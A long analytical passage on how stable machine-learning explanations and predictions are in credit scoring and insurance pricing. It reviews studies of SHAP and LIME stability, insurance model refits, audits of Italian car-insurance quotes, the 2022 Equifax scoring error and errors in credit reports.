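Visani and colleagues tried two stability indices for LIME on a gradient-boosted credit model. The variables stability index (VSI) measures how consistently LIME selects the same inputs when it is run repeatedly on the same decision. If it selects four inputs and two runs have three in common, the VSI is 0.75. The coefficients stability index (CSI) compares the inputs' coefficients between runs, allowing for differences no larger than the uncertainty in each run. A lender needs both, because LIME could select the same four inputs every time and still change their order or signs.

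### The choice of background data

Hwang and colleagues' results for Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset from which they used 45,000 borrowers, show the effect of the background records alone. The dataset has only ten fields, so the software could run all the subsets and had to sample only the background records. With 100 background records per run and an FT-Transformer, a type of neural network, the input with the largest contribution differed between two runs 43 per cent of the time. For 68 per cent of borrowers, the top input was not the same in all five runs.

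A larger background sample made the explanations more stable. The set of the three largest contributions differed in 49 per cent of pairs with 100 background records and in 19 per cent with 1,600. Explaining 9,000 borrowers once with 100 records took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. A lender that has to explain only its refusals could probably spend much more computing time on each one.

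Measures based on size detected none of this. Hwang and colleagues compared the straight-line distance between explanations with the distance they would expect from a randomised model of SHAP values. In their main tests, the share of pairs above that distance rounded to zero for every dataset and model.

A confident prediction didn't guarantee a stable explanation. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk, but no two of her five runs agreed on the three largest contributions. Her number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. She was an extreme case; for the median applicant, three inputs were among the top three in at least four of the five runs.

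Fixing the background data is the easiest way to make explanations repeatable, but it doesn't make them good. K-means, a popular shortcut that replaces the training data with about a hundred representative points, was the most repeatable method and gave nearly identical results from run to run. But Hwang and colleagues found that its explanations were also the furthest from those that used the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three inputs differed from the full-data explanations in 89 per cent of comparisons when K-means was used, and in only 6 per cent when random samples were used.

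Using k-means changes the background and therefore the comparison, which isn't necessarily wrong. US rules, for example, accept two different reference groups. But a lender should choose a comparison because it makes sense to the applicant or the regulator, not because a clustering program happened to produce it. It can then use the whole reference group, or one large fixed sample of it, for every applicant.

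### Refitting the model

Lin and Wang, who trained 100 boosted models on the same Taiwanese card accounts with different random seeds, ranked 79 inputs by their total SHAP contributions in each model. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1:

W = 12S / ( m² (n³ − n) )

Here m is the number of models, n is the number of inputs, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each input's total rank and the average total. W came to 0.9775. With 79 inputs, W depends mostly on whether important inputs stay far above unimportant ones, so a high value doesn't show that the top inputs keep their order. If fourth and fifth place swapped in half of all refits and nothing else changed, W would still be 0.99999.

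The ranks are more informative. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. A two-month payment delay in September was always in the top three. The September bill dropped out of the top four in 5 refits and the September payment in 22, so the usual top four changed in 22 to 27 of the 100 refits. Inputs in the middle of the list moved much more, and one had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Lin and Wang sensibly advise extra scrutiny before a lender uses an input with an unstable rank in an explanation to a customer. These rankings are for the whole portfolio, so they don't show how often the reasons changed for any one customer.

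Hwang and colleagues compared how much the explanations changed after refitting the model and after rerunning the explainer. Refitting generally had the larger effect on German Credit and the small medical dataset, while rerunning the explainer did on the two larger datasets. This is consistent with the fact that models usually vary more between training runs when they have few records to learn from.

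Lenders also refit because their customers change. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, John (2025) retrained models year by year on lending data from 2015 to 2024. The data, which appear to be simulated, include a recession in 2020 and 2021. From one year to the next, the inputs' average contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.991 to 0.998, where 1 means that they stayed in proportion. Kendall's tau was between 0.758 and 0.912, so 4 to 12 per cent of pairs of inputs changed order. At most one input dropped out of the top ten each year.

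In this experiment, the population, the model and the background can all change together, and a lender should want some of that change. For example, income and employment became more important during the recession, as one would expect. John tested three ways to stabilize the explanations. Taking the background from recent applicants was the most consistent. Another method uses a simpler model to pull contributions back towards past patterns. This is risky because the correction could hide that the credit model has started to rely on something new.

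In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) used data on UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020 and made defaults progressively rarer in the training data. Both SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable as defaults became rarer, and results were similar on two public credit datasets. This matters because defaults are rare in most good loan books. Hwang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since explanations varied more between runs for Give Me Some Credit, where 6.7 per cent of borrowers default, than for German Credit, where 30 per cent are bad risks. However, the two datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in stability to the default rate.

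SMOTE, the usual remedy for rare defaults, adds artificial examples of the rarer outcome to the training data, but it may not make explanations more stable. When Văduva and colleagues applied it to German Credit, CIES fell slightly for three of the four models and rose for XGBoost. On data on employee resignations, where the outcome was rarer, LightGBM's CIES fell from 0.94 to 0.70.

*Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) compares cost-sensitive models with ordinary versions on four public credit datasets. Lenders train cost-sensitive models to minimise money lost instead of the number of mistakes, so missing a default on a loan of 50,000 counts for more than missing one on a loan of 500. The cost-sensitive models performed better, but their SHAP and LIME explanations could be less stable.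 A likely reason is that a few large loans strongly influence the model. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) also concludes that predictive performance isn't enough to judge a model, and proposes adding measures of rank agreement to standard comparisons.

### How often would an applicant's four reasons change?

None of these studies measures it, though Hwang and colleagues come closest. On German Credit with the FT-Transformer, the set of four inputs with the largest contributions differed in 35.8 per cent of pairs of runs, compared with 14.3 per cent for the top two and 45.7 per cent for the top five. These figures are averages over four ways of choosing the background. One of them, K-means, hardly varies, so the rates for the other three were probably higher.

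So if a lender with this model and these settings ran the software twice, the top four would differ for about one applicant in three. There are several reasons why the rate for actual refusal notices could be higher or lower:

- Hwang and colleagues rank contributions by size, whatever their direction. The clean payment record in the worked example has the third-largest contribution, but it counts in the applicant's favour and can't be a reason for refusal.
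- They include everyone in the test data, while only refused applicants get a notice.
- Lenders group related inputs under one reason code, which hides swaps within a group.
- A lender that uses boosted trees, exact SHAP values and a fixed background will get the same four reasons however often it runs the software. For such a lender, only input errors and refits matter.

The missing experiment would take little work. A lender could take 500 recent refusals and regenerate each notice after a small input error, a rerun, a change of background data and a refit of the model, testing each separately. The experiment should count changes in the reason codes on the notice rather than in the contributions behind them. If 36 per cent of the notices changed, the standard error would be about two percentage points.

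### Stable and useless

Software that gave every applicant the same contributions would get a perfect score on every measure described so far. Văduva and colleagues prove that CIES equals 1 exactly when the explanation is the same for all the noisy copies. This property is desirable, as they say, but it also means that CIES can't distinguish a good explanation from one that is the same for every applicant.

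In Ralinirina and colleagues' tests, explanations that contained no information accidentally raised a model's robustness score. Their data concern malnutrition in Madagascar, with 253 records and 83 inputs, but the method would work the same way on loans. For some cases, SHAP gave every input in an XGBoost model a contribution of zero. The divergence is undefined when all the shares are zero, so the researchers added a tiny constant to each one. XGBoost with SHAP then scored 0.978 for robustness, the highest of the twelve combinations of model and explainer they tried.

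A test of faithfulness is supposed to catch this. Ralinirina and colleagues replace the inputs that the explanation ranks highest with average values, and calculate

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top inputs)| / |f(x)|

The fidelity formula gives 1 when removing the top inputs changes nothing, although the paper describes a high value as a sign that those inputs matter to the model. LIME's explanations of the neural network score 0.984, which means that removing the three inputs LIME ranked highest moved the prediction by less than 2 per cent on average. The overall Trust Score is the average of robustness and fidelity, so under the formula as printed, software that always named an input the model ignores would get a perfect score.

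An explanation that is the same for every applicant can score well even on a correct test of faithfulness. *OpenXAI* (2022), a public benchmark that scores explanation methods for stability and faithfulness, uses the weights of a logistic regression as the right answer in some of its tests. The gradient of the model's log-odds is the list of those weights, so it agrees perfectly with the right answer, although it would give every applicant the same reasons. Multiplying the gradient by the applicant's own values makes the explanation specific to that applicant, but in one such test this method did no better than random numbers on the measures of rank agreement.

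Stability and faithfulness can also conflict within one method. If LIME fits its line to a wider neighbourhood, repeated runs agree more, but the line describes the model less accurately near the applicant. *OptiLIME* treats this as a trade-off between stability, measured by the VSI and CSI, and how well the line fits, measured by R². It looks for the most stable explanation that is still relevant to the case. Setting separate minimum standards for stability and fit would be safer than averaging them into one score, as the Trust Score does, because an average lets an irrelevant explanation score well if it is very stable.

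Another simple check is to change an input that should affect the model's estimate. If the lender adds three late payments to an application and the estimate jumps, late payments should move up the list of reasons. An explanation that never changes fails this check. Passing these tests still doesn't prove that an explanation reflects how the model works, because people can design explanations to mislead an auditor.

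### From contributions to sentences

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* traced explanations through to the text that a loan officer might read. The August 2026 study used 32,581 public loan applications, and its combined model reached an AUC of 0.954. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but only one of their top three. LIME ranked owning a home outright first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The study still averaged the two methods, which gives a ranking that neither supports.

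The direction of the contributions also varied. Income raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the other half. The study calls this unstable, but differences between applicants aren't instability in the sense used here. An income of 50,000 can raise the estimated risk for someone who wants a large loan and lower it for someone who wants a small one. No standard sentence about the effect of income can therefore apply to every applicant. The study also sorted applicants into five groups and found that contributions within a group varied by more than their average. That measure is unreliable when positive and negative contributions cancel out, because the average is then close to zero.

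Previous defaults ranked sixteenth out of seventeen inputs by contribution, because the loan grade already reflects them. A refusal notice based on these contributions would mention the grade and leave out the defaults. It would be faithful to the model, but the applicant would not learn what they most need to know.

The last step was to give Phi-2, a small language model from 2023, the four largest contributions with their directions and ask for a short explanation. In the case the study examined, a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 had asked for a loan of $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model put the probability of default at 94 per cent. The size of the loan was by far the largest contribution, but Phi-2's explanation did not mention it. The explanation instead attributed the high risk to the applicant's income, age and venture, although all three had lowered the estimated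 risk and age was not among the four inputs supplied.

The software always picked the most likely next word, so it would have produced the same wrong text on every run and passed a stability test. An error rate can't be estimated from this one case, and Phi-2 is far weaker than the language models that a lender could use in late 2026. But a better model would still need checking. The study proposes three automatic checks, all of which the text about the $92,000 loan fails: every factor in the text must be one of those supplied, its direction must match the one supplied, and the largest supplied factor must appear.

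## Evidence from insurance pricing

An insurance premium has no cut-off, so a small change in an application can change any customer's price by any amount. Insurers usually start by estimating how many claims the customer will make in a year (the frequency) and the average cost of each claim (the severity).

technical premium = expected claims per year × expected cost per claim

A driver with 0.08 expected claims a year at 5,000 each has a technical premium of 400. Changes in the two estimates compound, so a refit that raises both by 10 per cent raises the premium by 21 per cent.

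An insurer with an unstable pricing model may charge very different premiums to similar customers, or to the same customer before and after a refit. Refits matter more in insurance than in lending because a borrower usually keeps the terms of her loan when the lender changes its model, while a car insurer sets a new price at every renewal, typically once a year.

### A refit that moves one factor

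Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, 300 of whom drive cars more than 20 years old. Its model sets a premium of 400 for newer cars and multiplies this by 0.90 for the old ones. A year later the insurer refits the model, and the factor for old cars rises to 1.20. The insurer then lowers all premiums by 0.9 per cent to keep its total income the same.

| Car | Customers | Old premium | New premium | Change |
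|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 years old | 9,700 | 400.0 | 396.4 | −0.9% |
| More than 20 years old | 300 | 360.0 | 475.7 | +32% |
| Average | 10,000 | 398.8 | 398.8 | 0 |

The owners of old cars pay 116 more, and the average premium gives no hint of it.

The change may also be mostly due to chance. If the insurer estimates the factor from a single year's claims, 0.90 corresponds to about 22 claims from the 300 cars and 1.20 to about 29. Even if the risk stayed the same, claim counts for a group this size would differ by seven or more between two years about a third of the time.

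### Measuring change curve by curve

Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, propose a way to identify which rating factors have changed after a model is refitted. They start from the statistician Leo Breiman's idea that small changes in the data hardly affect a stable model. Predictive stability means the predictions stay nearly the same after a refit. Structural stability means the parts of the model stay nearly the same too. This is more demanding because two parts can change in opposite directions without changing a customer's premium.

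The method works only for models that split into separate parts, which Côté and Côté call functionally transparent:

log(prediction) = constant + sum of one curve per field + sum of one surface per selected pair of fields

They compare the two versions of each curve or surface at every customer's values. The mean squared shape function distance (MSS) is

MSS = sum over all curves and surfaces of the average over customers of (new value − old value)²

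Each rating factor and each customer has its own share of this total. The square root, RMSS, is on the scale of the log prediction. Côté and Côté also report the mean relative dislocation, the average absolute percentage change in the predictions.

In the example, RMSS is 0.049 and the average change is 1.8 per cent. Both figures are small, even though 300 customers pay almost a third more. The breakdown is more useful, because it shows that the whole change comes from the age of the car. But MSS leaves out the constant, so a refit that raised every premium by 10 per cent would score zero.

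Côté and Côté used three public car insurance datasets, from Norway, Belgium and France, with between 100,021 and 183,999 policyholders and between 4 and 13 fields. They fitted each model to 70 per cent of the data, then refitted it from scratch after adding the remaining 30 per cent, keeping some records aside for testing throughout. They did this for claim frequency, claim severity and the total cost of claims, with four kinds of model:

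- A generalised linear model (GLM), the insurers' traditional regression, draws a straight line for each numerical field.
- A generalised additive model (GAM) draws a smooth curve instead.
- An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds stepped curves from many small trees and adds surfaces for some pairs of fields.
- XGBoost, the boosting program, combines many fields at once, so MSS can't measure it.

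The table gives results for the total cost of claims, which is closest to a premium. Deviance measures how badly the predictions fit the test data, so lower is better. Only figures from the same country are comparable. The last two columns concern a remedy called anchoring, which Côté and Côté did not try on the GAM.

| Data and model | RMSS | Average change | Deviance | Average change, anchored | Deviance, anchored |
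|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, GLM | 0.062 | 4.4% | 75.29 | 4.4% | 75.29 |
| Belgium, GAM | 0.213 | 7.9% | 103.58 | – | – |
| Belgium, EBM | 0.170 | 12.7% | 75.26 | 4.7% | 76.88 |
| Belgium, XGBoost | – | 9.3% | 74.92 | 3.7% | 75.11 |
| France, GLM | 0.091 | 6.4% | 47.13 | 6.4% | 47.13 |
| France, GAM | 12.214 | 9.9% | 46.17 | – | – |
| France, EBM | 0.180 | 14.3% | 46.00 | 1.7% | 46.35 |
| France, XGBoost | – | 9.1% | 46.22 | 2.4% | 46.32 |

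The GLM changed least in both countries. Côté and Côté recommend the EBM as a compromise between stability and accuracy, but before anchoring, its predictions changed more than XGBoost's in five of the nine comparisons across the three datasets and three outcomes. The EBM's advantage is that an insurer can see what changed.

In the Belgian frequency models, the age of the car contributed most to the GAM's instability. The old and new curves nearly coincided for most cars but separated for the oldest ones, where there was little data. They also separated at the extremes of latitude and policyholder age. The GAM's very large RMSS on the French data probably also comes from a few customers with unusual values, since its predictions changed by only 9.9 per cent on average. The EBM also changed because the refit often selected different pairs of fields.

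A model of this form also lets an insurer guarantee a limit on the ratio between anyone's new and old premiums. The insurer adds up the largest gap between the old and new versions of each part, including the constant, and takes the exponential of the sum. (Côté and Côté present this as a limit on the absolute difference, but with a logarithmic model it applies to the ratio.) Like the quick check for tree ensembles, the limit can be too cautious, because it may combine the curve's gap for a 23-year-old with the surface's gap for a 54-year-old.

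### Anchoring the new model to the old one

Anchoring, which Côté and Côté call sequential modelling, starts the refit from the old model's predictions, so the new model learns only a correction. It has no effect on a GLM's predictions, because a GLM reaches the same best fit from any starting point. A boosted model approaches its fit in small steps and stops before matching the data exactly, so the starting point affects its predictions. For EBM and XGBoost, anchoring reduced the average change in predictions by 30 to 88 per cent.

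Côté and Côté consider the increase in deviance negligible, since it was usually less than 1 per cent. But the gap in deviance between a GLM and the best flexible model is often only 1 or 2 per cent. Anchoring removed about 30 per cent of the EBM's advantage over the GLM on the French data and left the EBM clearly worse than the GLM on the Belgian data.

A simpler remedy is to keep the model's settings fixed between refits. For Belgian claim frequency, tuning gave the first XGBoost model trees three levels deep and the second trees five levels deep. Keeping the first model's settings cut the average change from 7.5 to 4.0 per cent without worsening the fit.

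The main limitation of the study is that its "new" data are a random sample of the old data, because the datasets have no dates and Côté and Côté could not hold back a later year. Risk therefore did not change between the two models, and almost all the movement measured in the study is unwanted. This makes it a good test for noise, but it favours anchoring because the old model could not be out of date. An anchored model might respond slowly to a real change in driving or repair costs. The paper also gives only one result per combination and does not show how much another random split would change it.

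### Comparing explanations instead

If a model doesn't split into curves, an insurer has to compare explanations from before and after the refit. Côté and Côté cite Zhao's 2026 study of home-equity lending as an example and note that this approach gives only an approximate answer for each field. If the explanations are SHAP values, the insurer has to keep the background data fixed, and even then it measures the model only indirectly, through the explanation method. The advantage of comparing explanations is that it works for both XGBoost and neural networks.

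Other common tools have similar problems. In *Model Transparency and Interpretability*, Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues (2022) review methods for explaining a fitted model and apply some of them to claim frequency in car insurance. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one field among customers and measures how much the model's error grows. They warn that the result can vary greatly between shuffles, and that shuffling can create impossible people, such as a man two metres tall who weighs 30 kg. An insurer that ran it once before a refit and once after could attribute a change in the result to the refit when it came from the shuffling.

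A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when one field is set to each possible value in turn for everybody. In an example from Delcaillau and colleagues, the outcome falls steeply with a field for half the cases and rises just as steeply for the other half. The plot is flat because it averages these opposite effects. They attribute the flatness to correlation between the fields, but the fields in their example are independent. Averaging could also hide the effect of refitting a model if the refit raised premiums for young drivers in cities and lowered them for those in the countryside.

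### Smooth and monotone networks

Premiums can also swing as a customer ages, even when the model stays the same. *Smoothness and monotonicity constraints for neural networks using ICEnet* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2023) observes that an unconstrained neural network may raise a driver's premium one year and lower it the next for no reason the insurer can explain. Answering the resulting questions costs money. Actuaries have long smoothed GLM coefficients by hand, but a neural network has no age coefficient to adjust.

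ICEnet smooths the predictions instead:

1. Take a customer and make a copy of her record for every possible driver age, leaving the other fields alone.
2. Run the network on all the copies, which gives her own curve of predicted claims by age.
3. Add a penalty to the training error if the curve is rough, and another if it moves in a forbidden direction.
4. Do the same for every constrained field and every customer while training the network.

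The roughness penalty is the square of the third difference, which for four neighbouring values a, b, c and d is

d − 3c + 3b − a

Suppose the network predicts 90, 84, 88 and 84 claims a year per 1,000 drivers at ages 24 to 27. The third difference is 84 − 264 + 252 − 90 = −18, and the penalty is its square, 324. If the predictions are 90, 87, 85 and 84, the third difference is zero and there is no penalty, although the line through them still bends. For a field where higher values should only raise the risk, the monotonicity penalty is the size of any fall in the prediction between neighbouring values. The insurer multiplies each penalty by a weight it chooses.

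Richman and Wüthrich trained a model on 610,206 French motor liability records and tested it on another 67,801. They required predicted claims to vary smoothly with five fields and to rise with three of them: the claims-history score, population density and vehicle power. These constraints added about 234 million artificial records to the training.

| Network | Test deviance, average of runs | Test deviance, combined runs |
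|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.2387 | 0.2383 |
| Smooth and monotone | 0.2388 | 0.2385 |

The constraints made the fit less than 0.1 per cent worse, and single training runs varied by more than that. With monotonicity alone, the average was 0.2385, slightly better than without constraints, so smoothing seems to account for the slight worsening. Averaging the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts improved the fit and also makes refits more stable, because the result depends less on any one start.

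A wrong constraint reduces accuracy far more. In a simulation, Richman and Wüthrich forced the prediction to move in only one direction as a field increased, although the field's true effect rises and falls. This raised the mean squared error from 1.029 to 1.134. Unpredictable random noise accounts for about 1 of that, so the avoidable error grew more than fourfold. Claim rates don't necessarily move in one direction with age, and they smoothed the effect of driver age without forcing a direction.

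They also warn that badly chosen weights guarantee neither smoothness nor monotonicity, so training a network this way isn't enough for the proof from monotonicity described earlier. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) penalises the curvature of each field's main effect but doesn't penalise interactions, to avoid too many penalties. An interaction could therefore still make a customer's premium jump in that model, whereas ICEnet smooths each customer's whole curve.

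A curve that is smooth across ages can still change when the model is refitted. In Côté and Côté's tests, the GAM curves were smooth but changed a great deal between refits where there was little data.

### Audits of live quotes

Outsiders can study an insurer's pricing model by requesting quotes, even though they can't refit it. Fabris, Mishler and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021). In July 2020, they requested quotes for 2,160 invented drivers on a popular comparison website and collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies. The profiles varied in gender, birthplace, age, city, car, yearly mileage and claims history. Each round of requests held the last five fixed and tried every combination of gender and birthplace in random order. In 71 of the 180 rounds, they repeated the first request at the end to measure how much quotes for identical requests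 differed.

*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 requests and some different profiles. The table shows the effect of changing a single field.

| Comparison | Year | Median difference, cheapest quote | Cheapest quotes within €5 | Median difference, average of five cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Naples, not Milan | 2020 | €27 | 27% | €53 |
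| Born in Naples, not Milan | 2024 | €29 | 10% | €113 |
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | 2020 | €57 | 30% | €84 |
| Born in Laos, not Milan | 2020 | €56 | 30% | €78 |
| Born in Morocco, not Milan | 2024 | €125 | 0% | €252 |
| Born in China, not Milan | 2024 | €103 | 10% | €128 |
| Woman, not man | 2020 | €0 | 78% | €0 |
| Woman, not man | 2024 | €0 | 89% | €0 |
| Identical request | 2020 | €0 | 93% | €0 |
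| Identical request | 2024 | €0 | 98% | €0 |

Italy's insurance regulator had asked companies in 2014 to stop using country of birth. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, so no insurer could have estimated a reliable factor for them from its own claims. Yet when Fabris and colleagues checked one company's website that December, the median surcharge for a driver born in Laos was €213, and some surcharges exceeded €1,000. The effect is large and looks deliberate, rather than the result of a model fitting noise.

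The results for gender look more like instability. EU law forbids insurers to use gender in setting premiums, and neither sex paid more overall. But in 2020, changing only the driver's gender could move the average of the five cheapest quotes by more than €170 in either direction. Much of the variation in the cheapest quote came from differences in which companies made an offer. In the 5 per cent of pairs where the woman fared worst, the company with the man's cheapest quote was missing from her results in 84 per cent of cases. One insurer's decision not to quote can therefore make a customer's best price jump, even if every company's pricing model is smooth.

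*Pricing risk* (Byrne, 2024), an Irish audit of nearly 40,000 quotes from ten insurers, found no gender gap. Location was the most important factor after claims history and age, and a past claim raised premiums disproportionately in areas that were already expensive. Byrne acknowledges that such a study can't explain the prices it measures.

An auditor sees only the final price, which may include a commercial mark-up unrelated to the risk model. Fabris and colleagues found that tripling the yearly mileage hardly changed the quotes. The models may ignore mileage, but Fabris and colleagues suspect that insurers give it little weight because they can't verify it. Repeated audits can't isolate the effect of refitting a model either, because both the companies offering quotes and the invented drivers changed between 2020 and 2024.

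The choice of statistics can affect a finding of discrimination as much as the quotes do. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, the researcher Huang tested 34 Illinois insurers for indirect discrimination, using premiums by postcode. Huang found it at none of them with the usual formula for the standard error, but at all 34 with a corrected formula. Huang presents this as an illustration of the method, because the data have serious limitations.

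None of these audits tested small changes to a customer's details. Fabris and colleagues compared drivers aged 18, 25 and 32, and mileages of 10,000 and 30,000 kilometres. To find price jumps between similar customers, an auditor would have to change the date of birth by a day or the mileage by 500 kilometres, and repeat each request to measure how much the quotes vary for identical details.

### When premiums ought to move

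Insurers refit their models because more data make the estimates more precise and because repair costs and driving habits change. If old cars in the example really cost 476 a year to insure, keeping their premium at 360 makes other customers pay the difference. A competitor with a better model could also attract those customers by charging them less. The EU insurance authority's call for robust models therefore can't reasonably mean that premiums should never change.

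An insurer can't immediately tell a real change in claims from luck. One answer is to adjust the factor only part of the way at each refit. If the insurer closes half the gap between the old and new factors (on the log scale) each time, the premium for an old car goes from 360 to about 416, then 447, then 463, before any scaling. If the higher claims were a fluke, the factor will come back down with the next year's data, before customers have paid the full increase. Anchoring has a similar effect, although the insurer doesn't choose the fraction directly.

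The insurer can instead adopt the new model at once and cap each customer's increase. With a cap of 10 per cent a year, the owner of an old car pays 396 in the first year, 436 in the second and the full 476 in the third. If the new estimate is right, the insurer gives up about 36,000 over the first two years, or 0.9 per cent of one year's premiums. The cap also creates a new price difference between similar customers. In the first year, a renewing customer pays 396, while a new customer with the same car and record pays 476.

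## Evidence from lending in practice

Researchers can audit insurers by requesting quotes for invented drivers, but they can't easily do this with loans, because lenders check each applicant's identity and credit file. Most of the evidence about unstable decisions on real borrowers comes from studies of credit reports, a few mistakes that became public, and what companies and supervisors choose to disclose.

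### A wrong date at Equifax

Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, sells lenders credit scores and the attributes behind them, such as whether a consumer has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on a server that calculates scores. According to a consent order (CFPB, 2025), some scoring models then calculated date-based attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. The error lasted until 8 April. It affected the inputs to the scoring formulas, which included FICO's, but not the formulas themselves.

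An error in the fixed date can move different people's scores in opposite directions. If the date were a year too early, a late payment from 30 months ago would look only 18 months old, and a six-year-old account would look five years old. Both mistakes would usually lower a score. But a payment missed last month would fall after the fixed date, so the software might ignore it and give a score that was too high.

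According to the CFPB's order, more than 600,000 consumers had scores that were at least 10 points too low. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 consumers had a shift of 25 points or more. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* quotes an unnamed source on mortgage scores, and a letter to Equifax from Senator Warren's office cites figures for one big bank.

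| Source | Scores counted | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Over 600,000 consumers | At least 10 points too low |
| CFPB | 139,000 consumers | Down by 25 points or more |
| Equifax | Under 300,000 consumers | 25 points or more, direction not stated |
| National Mortgage Professional | About 88% of mortgage scores | None |
| National Mortgage Professional | Under 9% of mortgage scores | Up to 10 points |
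| National Mortgage Professional | Under 3% of mortgage scores | 11 to 20 points |
| National Mortgage Professional | Under 1% of mortgage scores | More than 20 points |
| Office of Senator Warren | 18% of one bank's applicants | 8 points on average |

The two counts of 25-point changes are compatible if Equifax's count includes scores that rose. In that case, up to 161,000 people may have had scores at least 25 points too high. They had no reason to complain, and a lender that wrongly approved some of them would have noticed the mistake only if they defaulted.

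The error was also hard to see in average scores, because an average error of 8 points for 18 per cent of the bank's applicants would change the overall average by at most 1.4 points.

A 25-point drop is large for an individual. If every 40 points on the score double the odds of repayment, losing 25 adds 0.43 to the log-odds of default, nearly as much as a false late payment adds in the worked example.

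### How many decisions changed

None of these sources gives an exact count of changed decisions. Equifax said that, based on its initial analysis, "only a small number" of the consumers whose scores had shifted may have received a different decision. Nearly three years later, the CFPB's order said that thousands of consumers may have been offered worse terms. The Washington Times (2022) goes further, relaying a Wall Street Journal report that wrongly low scores led lenders to reject applications and that some customers got the wrong interest rate.

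Suppose that 0.25 per cent of applicants have any given score near a lender's cut-off. A 10-point fall would then change approval to refusal for 2.5 per cent of applicants, and a 25-point fall would do so for 6.25 per cent. Applying these rates to the CFPB's counts, and taking every fall at its minimum size, gives about 20,000 refusals. The true number was probably lower, because this estimate assumes that every wrong score went to a lender deciding on a new loan. Lenders also buy scores to review existing accounts, and many consider more than the score. However, the estimate leaves out people who got the loan at a higher price.

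Mortgage applicants had some protection from a fall in one bureau's score, because US mortgage lenders usually use the middle one of an applicant's three bureau scores. If an applicant's scores are 700, 690 and 680, and the 690 is Equifax's, a 25-point fall in that score lowers the middle score by only 10 points, to 680. If Equifax's score was already the lowest, the middle score doesn't change. If the lender buys a single score, as many car lenders do, and it comes from Equifax, the applicant's score falls by the full 25 points. Senator Warren's office says that one large auto lender had several thousand applicants whose scores changed by at least 25 points.

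The error would also have affected the reasons given to applicants. An applicant might have read that her last late payment was too recent, when the software had got its age wrong. That reason would have accurately described what the model used, but it would have been false. Checking her credit report might not have revealed the mistake, because the report could list the right payment dates while the server miscalculated the time since then.

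A robustness certificate covering score errors of up to 10 points would have given no guarantee for the 139,000. Tests that add independent random errors to each application would also have missed that this error hit a large share of a lender's applicants in the same three weeks.

The CFPB found that Equifax had failed to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires, and that putting "test code" on a live scoring server was an unfair practice. Its order of 17 January 2025 imposed a $15 million penalty, which also covers the company's handling of disputes and identity theft, according to the bureau's case page, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. Equifax consented to the order without admitting wrongdoing, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). New York's attorney general reached a separate settlement over the same error. National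 Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that the company had offered to reimburse lenders for adjusting interest rates. Both authorities acted against the supplier of the scores over the accuracy of its data, not over whether lenders' decisions were stable.

### Errors in credit reports

Ordinary mistakes in credit files get less attention than the Equifax error, but they happen constantly. The best measurement of their effect is still a study that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent to Congress in December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their reports from the three bureaus and dispute apparent errors, then compared credit scores before and after the corrections.

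| Outcome | Consumers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a potentially material error in at least one report | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5.2% |

Car lenders might use these tiers to set interest rates, so the last row is close to a flip rate measured on real people. With this sample size, the margin of error is about ±1.4 percentage points. Two-fifths of the people whose scores changed moved into a better tier.

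The 5.2 per cent is too high in one respect, because a consumer counts if any of her three reports had such an error, and a lender may see only one of them. But it also leaves out errors that the consumer overlooked or the bureau refused to correct. Few people dispute a mistake that helps them, so the study provides little evidence about people in a better tier than they deserve. The figure is also old. Since the study, for example, the bureaus have removed tax liens and civil judgments from credit reports.

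In 2024, Consumer Reports and the non-profit WorkMoney asked volunteers to check their own credit reports. Of the more than 4,000 who took part, 44 per cent found at least one error, and 27 per cent found a serious one. People who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer, and nobody recalculated the volunteers' scores after a correction. The figures are therefore not evidence that the share of people in the wrong tier has risen since 2012.

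The CFPB's order against Equifax provides details that a consumer survey can't. A second coding error in March 2022 duplicated disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 files, and Equifax took until at least November to finish removing them. The CFPB also found that entries Equifax had deleted after a dispute could return, for instance when a debt passed to a new collector. The applicant in an earlier example, refused because of somebody else's late payment, gets the loan once the entry is removed. If the entry returns before her next application, she is refused again, although she has done nothing differently.

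### Noisier scores for people with thin files

Some people's credit scores are less reliable because their credit files have few entries, even if every entry is correct. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson studied how well US credit scores predict default for different groups. They found that scores were noisier for minority and low-income borrowers, by roughly 5 to 10 per cent on their measures of accuracy. Most of the difference came from these groups' credit files, which tend to contain less information, and fitting a better model to the same files did little to reduce it. Using a model of the mortgage market, they estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would roughly halve the gap in approval rates.

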